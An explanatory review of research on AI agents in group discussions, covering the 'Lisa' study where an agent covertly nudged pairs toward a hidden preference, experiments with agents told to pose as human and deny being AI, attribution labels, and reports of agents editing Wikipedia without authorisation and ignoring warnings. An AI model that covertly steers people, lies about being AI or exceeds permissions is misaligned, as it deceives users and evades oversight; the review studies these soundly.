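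Limits also need to be settings that people can check. One participant described telling the agent to respond less. The agent agreed, but the participant had no idea whether anything had changed.

### At the table, at the edge or in another room

Johnson and colleagues tested the effects of an interface that restricts where an agent is. They recruited 18 pairs of friends, colleagues or partners for video calls with "Lisa", a voice agent running on GPT-4o. Each pair played consultants to a fictional school in three discussions of 12 to 15 minutes, in which they designed a set of pizzas, planned a course on global citizenship and ranked the facilities for a school on Mars.

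One member of each pair had a strong starting preference and the other a flexible one. Lisa was instructed to nudge each pair towards a preference they didn't know it had. For Mars, for example, this was to put cultural and creative spaces first.

Several rules governed when Lisa could talk:

- It could be heard only during a "speaking window" of up to five seconds. If a person started talking, the system muted it immediately.
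- Saying its name opened a window, and so did following up within five seconds of its last remark.
- After three seconds of silence it could speak unasked, but at most twice in a row, and only if enough time had passed since it last took part.
- At other times it could raise a virtual hand if a second model judged its point relevant. If it hadn't spoken for two minutes, it raised its hand whether or not it had a relevant point.

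At an ordinary pace, a speaker says about 13 words in five seconds. Some of Lisa's quoted answers are over 30 words long, so the five-second window may have limited when Lisa could start talking more than how long it could continue.

Each pair used three versions of the interface, one per discussion:

| Mode | Where Lisa was | Who controlled it | What pairs usually did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundtable | At the table, as prominent as the people | Nobody directly; it followed the rules for speaking | Told it to wait, then invited it in later |
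| Peripheral | At the edge, smaller, able to listen and raise a hand | Either person could invite it in or send it out | Invited it in and left it there |
| Breakout | In a private room for each person, unable to hear the shared discussion | Each person, by entering or leaving | Agreed on what to ask, then reported back |

At the table, people gave Lisa extra turns that the rules didn't require. They asked it to speak during lulls and had it check conclusions they already agreed on, which gave it more chances to push its preference. Some held back from interrupting because their partner was watching. A limit on unprompted speech doesn't prevent people from offering turns out of politeness.

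The button for sending Lisa out had little effect for a similar reason. Most pairs who invited it in kept it there for the rest of the discussion, even when it visibly frustrated them. Removing it took an extra click and sometimes an explanation ("Why'd you kick her out?" one participant asked), and partners often gave way to avoid friction. An agent that returned to the edge by itself after each answer would avoid this problem. In example exchanges from *Jarvis* (2026), a voice agent for group conversations, somebody says "Agent, go ahead" and it makes its point. The permission covers only one remark, so nobody has to withdraw it later. Of the 23 participants, 18 rated Jarvis's interventions as helpful.

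The peripheral mode still made some difference. Pairs often worked out their own ideas before inviting Lisa in, and it then spent more of its time building on those ideas and less supplying new ones. Participants with strong preferences also reported checking the validity of its claims more often than in the other two modes. Peripheral was the most popular mode overall.

With private rooms, Lisa took no turns in the shared discussion, but its ideas still entered through the people who had talked to it. One participant asked about cooking as a way to bring students together. Lisa praised the idea and worked in its own theme by suggesting that students trace where each ingredient came from. Another pair had agreed on cultural experiences, but they came back from their rooms talking about trade, which set the direction for the rest of the discussion. People rarely challenged Lisa in private,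 and they didn't notice its influence because it sounded like agreement.

The rooms also made pairs more competitive. In one pair, both people asked Lisa for help defeating the other's argument. Participants tended to report only the parts of Lisa's answers that supported their side, and their partners couldn't check.

Participants' ratings of how much Lisa had influenced the final decision, from 0 to 100, didn't differ significantly between the three modes. This is only weak evidence that place makes no difference, because a study of eighteen pairs could easily miss a moderate effect and people can't rate influence they didn't notice. The modes also changed both how visible Lisa was and how much control people had over it, so the study can't separate the effects of the two. Participants with strong preferences reported slacking off less at the table, with an overall p-value of 0.046, but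 the test statistic in the paper corresponds to 0.056, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

### Facilitators that leave the ideas to people

Making an agent a facilitator is meant to keep it out of the argument entirely. In the charity chats, this had no significant effect on how much the groups agreed. Two larger experiments used hidden-profile tasks, like the one most of Stasser and Titus's groups failed.

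Alsobay and colleagues asked 281 groups of five to choose a host city for a sporting event. The best city scored 6 and the runner-up 2, counting good facts minus bad ones, but the facts each person had favoured the runner-up. Some groups had a GPT-4o facilitator, which was given none of the facts and was meant to get input from everyone and track the pros and cons. Other groups had a human facilitator, a single written reminder to share information, or no help.

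The AI facilitator got groups to share more information, mainly by drawing out the people who contributed least. Neither the AI nor a human facilitator significantly improved the groups' decisions.

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result. In the experiment, 138 groups of three chose among candidates for a university job. After new messages, the GPT-5 facilitator scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100: a summary, a nudge to someone quiet, and a devil's advocate message if the group seemed to be agreeing too fast. It posted only if the best option scored above 70. If someone wrote a message while it was preparing its own, the system discarded the draft and started again. The facilitator had no access to the candidates' ratings.

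| Facilitator | Groups that all chose the best candidate | Private facts shared about that candidate, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 46 (32.6%) | 1.7 |
| Private messages to each member | 26 of 46 (56.5%) | 1.9 |
| Messages to the whole group | 26 of 46 (56.5%) | 2.3 |

People sent about as many messages in all three conditions, and their words were divided about as evenly among them. The facilitator therefore helped without noticeably reducing how much people talked, but it didn't make their participation more equal.

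The experiments differed in too many ways to show that the threshold helped, even though the facilitator that posted every 90 seconds didn't improve decisions. Alsobay and colleagues used larger groups and an older model, and everyone started with facts that favoured the same wrong city. Córdova and colleagues gave each person facts that pointed to a different candidate, so no group started with a majority for the wrong answer. Testing the threshold would require running the same facilitator on the same task with and without it.

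The measure of success also favours anything that helps people agree. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and members earned a bonus for doing so. The odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high in facilitated groups. Some of the gain may therefore have come from persuading the third member in groups where two were already right. A team that decides by majority might benefit less.

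Groups may ignore an agent that facilitates their discussion. *Exploring The Impact Of Proactive Generative AI Agent Roles* (Mukhopadhyay, Salubre and colleagues, 2026) compared two agents in digital escape rooms with 24 participants. One offered summaries and ways to organise the group, and the other proposed ideas and answered questions. The facilitator had limited impact, and groups sidelined it over time. The agent that proposed ideas disrupted their flow. Teams under time pressure may have little patience for either kind of agent.

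The private facilitator in the hiring task is the more promising design for a crowded channel, because it matched the shared one's success rate without posting in the group chat. With 46 groups in each condition, the true success rates could still differ by quite a lot. Participants also rated the shared facilitator higher on all eight questions about it, seven of them significantly. Some disliked that everyone received different messages, and they had some reason to be wary. Although this facilitator had no candidate to promote, Lisa did have a preference, and people were least likely to notice it in the private rooms.

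## Showing who contributed what

A team can show readers where each post comes from instead of limiting what agents post. It can keep three kinds of record, all of them incomplete.

| Record | What a reader can do with it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A label on each agent's message | Filter out agents' posts, or give them less weight | Whether ten agents' posts come from one source |
| A trace of each idea through later edits | Credit Lena for the audit, even in a summary that an agent wrote | Whether the idea is any good |
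| The name of the principal behind each agent | Group posts by person, and know whom to complain to | Whether that person agrees with what the agent wrote |

### Twenty posts and one supporter

Suppose someone proposes moving the weekly release from Thursday to Friday. Twenty supportive posts follow from eight accounts, so the idea looks popular. Grouping the posts by principal gives a different picture:

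| Principal | Who posted | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Four agents | 11 |
| Omar | Three agents | 8 |
| Lena | Lena herself | 1 |

Labels alone would show that agents wrote 19 of the 20 posts, but not whether the seven agents belong to seven different people. Naming the principals would reduce the eight apparent supporters to three. If Omar's agents only repeated a reason that one of Ruth's agents had given, a trace would show that. Only Lena has said herself that she wants the change. Ruth and Omar may not have an opinion yet, since agents can post unprompted.

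A name beside each post may not be enough. In Weaver and colleagues' email experiment, repetition swayed even the students who knew there was only one writer. Combining Ruth's 11 posts into a single entry would probably work better, because readers would no longer see the repetition.

### Teammates nobody recognised

People are bad at spotting agents told to pass as human. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) put 905 people into groups of three for a ten-minute text chat. The groups ranked survival items, discussed a dilemma about a self-driving car or invented a film plot. Some groups had three people, and others had one or two agents in place of people. None of the participants knew beforehand that agents might be present.

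Every member appeared as Kevin, Stuart or Bob. The agents wrote at most 20 words at a time, made small spelling mistakes and denied being AI if anyone asked. Each checked the chat about every 25 seconds and had a 50% chance of posting, or roughly 12 messages per chat. Some agents were supportive, while contrarian ones were instructed to challenge suggestions and be blunt and mildly dismissive.

Participants identified 30.8% of the agents as AI but also mistook 27.6% of their human teammates for AI, so they could barely tell the two apart. Labels would have identified the agents and kept people from being mistaken for AI.

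The agents still affected the groups. The table compares groups of two people and one agent with all-human groups, showing differences in standard deviations. Psychological safety is the feeling that it's safe to speak up or make mistakes. The raters who scored the discussions didn't know which groups had agents.

| Agent | Psychological safety | Discussion quality |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive | +0.15 (not significant) | +0.59 |
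| Contrarian | –0.67 | –0.86 |

In the survival task, however, people who had worked with a contrarian agent improved their own rankings more than people from all-human groups did. The estimates in the table may describe only one of the three tasks. They have about 65 degrees of freedom, which fits the number of groups that did a single task. Combining all three tasks would have given nearly three times as many.

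Yan and colleagues conclude that disclosure alone is not enough, because the effects remained after they adjusted for how well each person had detected the agents. But nearly everyone was guessing, so a good detection score was mostly luck and adjusting for it can't show much. No group had labels, so we don't know what labels would have changed. A rude person might well have had the same effect as a rude agent.

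Ordinary workplace agents are easier to recognise. Nearly everyone paired with an agent in Ju and Aral's advertising experiment guessed correctly.

### When a label lowers the mark

Labels can make readers undervalue good work. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. If disclosing AI use hurts people's reputations, some will stop doing it. A platform can avoid this problem for agents with their own accounts by labeling their work automatically.

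The penalty may fade as people get used to AI. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company. Reviewers rated engineers 9% less competent when the label on otherwise identical work mentioned AI. Nearly all the drop came from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI (*d* = –0.46, versus –0.02 for those who had).

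Butler's team then ran its own test with 447 software engineers at Microsoft, of whom 97.8% used AI to write code. Each engineer reviewed the same four pieces of code, with randomly assigned notes about whether the author had used AI and was junior or senior. The AI note had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or the author. The estimated effect on competence ratings was –0.03 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from –0.13 to 0.06, which rules out a penalty as large as the one in China.

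Some reviewers may not have noticed the AI note, which was part of a short message above the code. In one set of written comments, 12% of the comments on code with the note mentioned AI, as did 3% of the comments on code without it. Most of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools.

Reviewers rated the same code 0.15 standard deviations lower when its author was presented as junior, and rated the author's competence 0.18 lower. Naming an agent's principal could introduce the same bias, leading reviewers to judge a senior engineer's agent more favorably than a new recruit's.

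Outside programming, swapping labels can change which text people prefer. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people chose between human and AI versions of texts in a given literary style. When the labels were swapped so that the AI's text was labeled human, they chose it 61.5% of the time, more often than under the true labels. AI evaluators also favored text labeled human, and describing the AI as "award-winning" didn't remove the bias. An agent that rates its colleagues' ideas may therefore mark down posts with an AI label.

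The effect of calling something AI-written can also depend on what appears alongside it. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which people read Airbnb profiles, all written by humans. Calling a profile AI-written lowered trust only when readers believed the set mixed human and AI profiles. A channel that people share with agents is also a mix of human and AI writing. In the tangram game, too, people were less willing to copy partners they took to be AI.

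### Labels and persuasion

A label that lowers trust doesn't necessarily reduce an agent's influence. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), participants read AI-written messages about public policies, which moved their views by an average of 9.74 percentage points. Of those who saw a label naming an AI or a human author, 94.6% believed it. But the labels had no significant effect on how far views moved, how accurate participants found the message or whether they would share it.

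Other experiments did find an effect. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that AI labels made online content seem less accurate but had only limited other effects. An earlier survey, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), describes an experiment in which people were more willing to act on a model's legal advice than on a lawyer's, until they learned the source. It also describes one in which the same arguments were less persuasive with an AI label.

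On this evidence, a team shouldn't rely on labels to offset the influence that agents gain by writing more. The effect of labels varies too much with the readers and the subject, and labeling every agent message leads readers to give less weight to a report of a failed test, just as they do to a repetitive progress note.

### Wikipedia's rules for bots

Wikipedia has had bots since 2002, so its editors have long experience with contributors that work faster than people. In its 2024 version, Wikipedia's bot policy for the English edition set these rules:

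- Each bot has its own account, usually with "Bot" at the end of the name. Its page names the operator's account, and the operator has to repair any damage.
- A group of experienced volunteers approves each task, typically after a short supervised trial.
- A bot makes no more than 20 edits a minute without explicit approval, and slower editing is preferable for tasks that aren't urgent.
- An approved bot gets a flag that hides its edits by default from the list of recent changes.
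- If a bot edits at another user's request, it has to name that user, usually in the note that accompanies the edit.

The speed limit alone wouldn't protect anyone's attention, since 20 edits a minute is 28,800 a day. The flag helps readers much more. In the release channel, a similar flag would hide the agent's eight progress notes by default but keep them available to anyone who wanted them. Fewer people may notice a bot's mistakes when its edits are hidden, so it makes sense to approve the bot first.

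The rule about naming the requester would suit an agent that a whole channel shares, such as Claude Tag. It has no single principal, but a person usually requests each task. Posts that nobody requested could count as the agent's own, so that they don't look like support from a team member.

The approval system works because most bots do narrow, repetitive jobs. The policy generally bars unsupervised bots from making changes that need judgement, including spelling corrections. Almost everything an agent says in a discussion needs judgement, so a team could approve progress notes this way much more easily than arguments about a release date.

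### Agents that edit at human speed

In early March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing articles on the English Wikipedia and created several new ones. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that volunteers recognised the writing as AI-generated, and that the account then disclosed it was an agent built with Claude. Editors blocked it. Some argued that the existing bot rules covered such agents, but others pointed out that an agent can match a person's editing pace and volume, so limits on editing speed won't catch it.

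Identifying the agent's operator was harder. The agent posted the name of its supposed operator, but editors couldn't simply trust it, and Wikipedia has strict rules against revealing users' identities. The operator later objected to the editors' efforts to find out who ran the agent, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned*. Wikipedia's bot policy largely avoids this conflict because it asks for the operator's Wikipedia account, which can be under a pseudonym. Editors can use the account to group an operator's bots and to contact the operator.

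An operator can also refuse to cooperate. Later that month, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which edited through home internet connections and ignored warnings. In October, Muncaster (2026) reported in *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* that OpenAI agents had made unauthorised edits to wikis belonging to the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) notes that the foundation said only that it "believes" OpenAI operated them. The edits were on pages that general readers don't see.

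The main rules that Wikipedia's editors added in early 2026 restrict AI-written text, whoever posts it. English Wikipedia's earlier guideline only banned using AI to write articles from scratch. In March, editors extended the ban to generating or rewriting article content, with exceptions such as some translation. People may still ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing and accept those they have checked, according to Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the change, had agents in mind as well as people, and said that "an AI agent can just run wild 24 hours per day."

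The German Wikipedia went further in February, voting 208 to 108 for a ban on AI-generated content. *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that the ban also covers discussion pages, so it applies directly to agents that post many comments in a debate, though enforcing it still depends on recognising AI-generated text.

### Tags on code

Open-source projects can record AI help in the code's history. Git, the software that most of them use to track changes, stores a message with each change, and developers can add standard lines to that message. In the Linux kernel, a "Signed-off-by" line names a person who vouches for their right to submit the change. A line such as "Co-authored-by" can name an AI tool. Together, these lines can show that AI helped and who is responsible for the change, and they stay with the change after review.

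Projects disagree about whether to have rules at all. In September 2026, contributors to the collection of proposals for changing Bitcoin debated *Add AI policy* (2026). One said that, for now, the project didn't want changes that autonomous agents had opened or driven. Another saw no value in a policy and wrote, "Just reject bad or low quality work."

Judging code only on its quality would avoid penalising good code for being labelled as AI-generated. But reviewers would have to read bad code before rejecting it, and busy projects lack the time. A disclosure rule lets reviewers sort submissions before reading them, provided that contributors follow it, which one-time contributors have little reason to do.

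### Text with two authors

A simple label also works badly when a person and an agent write something together. Suppose Ruth's agent drafts an 80-word release note. Ruth changes "Friday" to "Monday" and adds ten words about the customer's audit. The agent wrote 79 of the final 90 words, or 88%, so "AI-generated" describes most of the text. But Ruth supplied the new date and the reason for it, which are the parts that matter.

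The document's edit history would credit Ruth with those changes, even though Lena raised the point about the audit. A link in the note to Lena's message would show where the point came from, and the team could instruct its agents to add such a link whenever they write up a decision. If Ruth pasted in the agent's draft from another program, the history would credit her with all 90 words.

Code has the same problem. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), which surveyed reviewers about AI-written pull requests, notes that prompting, generating, editing and checking can be so intertwined that a reviewer can't tell where the AI's part ends. It suggests testing whether other evidence would help, such as logs of the checks someone ran or records of why they made a change. Reviewers may learn more about whether the code works from that evidence than from the percentage that AI wrote.

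### One voice for several people

Some systems hide who contributed a point. *Can You Say This for Me?* (Shen, McMahan and colleagues, 2026) presents SecondVoice, a system for people who hesitate to speak in face-to-face meetings. Everyone wears a headset that shows the room with a virtual character, Bob, sitting at the table. To make a point through Bob, a person privately chooses whether to question, challenge, agree or suggest, then picks a topic and one of three points that the system proposes. The system rewords the point, and Bob raises his hand and says it without naming the person.

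Sixteen students in four groups tried SecondVoice and an anonymous text board. Eight said they had used Bob to express something they didn't say aloud, and three said the same of the board, though the difference wasn't quite statistically significant (p = 0.0625). Bob spoke 13 times in the logged sessions. Four of those remarks led to related discussion within 20 seconds, including one about drinking water that four people took up. The researchers saw nothing similar after the six posts on the board.

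An agent can therefore help a quiet person be heard rather than crowd them out. But an "AI" label on Bob's remarks would mislead the group, because a person chose each point. Bob's rewording can also change the point. Bob once expanded a participant's remark into a longer claim, which the participant marked as only partly correct. Another participant worried that someone else might take credit for a good idea.

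Sharing one voice also makes it hard to count supporters. Shen and colleagues warn that repeated remarks from Bob could come from several people or from one. They say they didn't observe such misuse, but one participant came close by saying aloud that Candidate C looked ideal and then having Bob agree, which made one supporter sound like two.

Naming the authors afterwards would restore the exposure that the system is meant to reduce. A compromise would be to show only how many people contributed to Bob's remarks. In the logged sessions, five people supplied all 13 remarks, and two of them supplied eight. In a group of four, even a count could reveal who contributed.

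### When nearly everything has a label

A label becomes less informative as agents write more. If a fraction *p* of posts have an AI label, the average information in knowing whether a post has one, measured in bits, is:

information = –*p* log₂ *p* – (1 – *p*) log₂ (1 – *p*)

A yes-or-no label provides the most information, an average of 1 bit per post, when half the posts are labelled. The average falls to 0.47 bits at 90%, the share of pull requests that AI wrote at He and colleagues' company, and to 0.29 bits at 95%, as in the thread of 20 posts. The label still helps a reader find Lena's post, but it can't help them choose among the other 19. If the label also covers people who used AI for a spelling check, the few human posts may be labelled too, and readers couldn't use the label to find them.

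Labels also don't reduce the amount of reading. If each agent post has 80 words and Lena's has 20, the thread has 1,540 words and takes almost six and a half minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Wikipedia's editors needed a separate remedy for this problem. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* reports that in 2025 they let administrators delete certain AI-generated articles quickly.

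A team can save time by using the labels to collapse posts. Showing one post per principal would cut the thread to 180 words, or about 45 seconds of reading. Readers would miss anything important in the 17 hidden posts unless they opened them.
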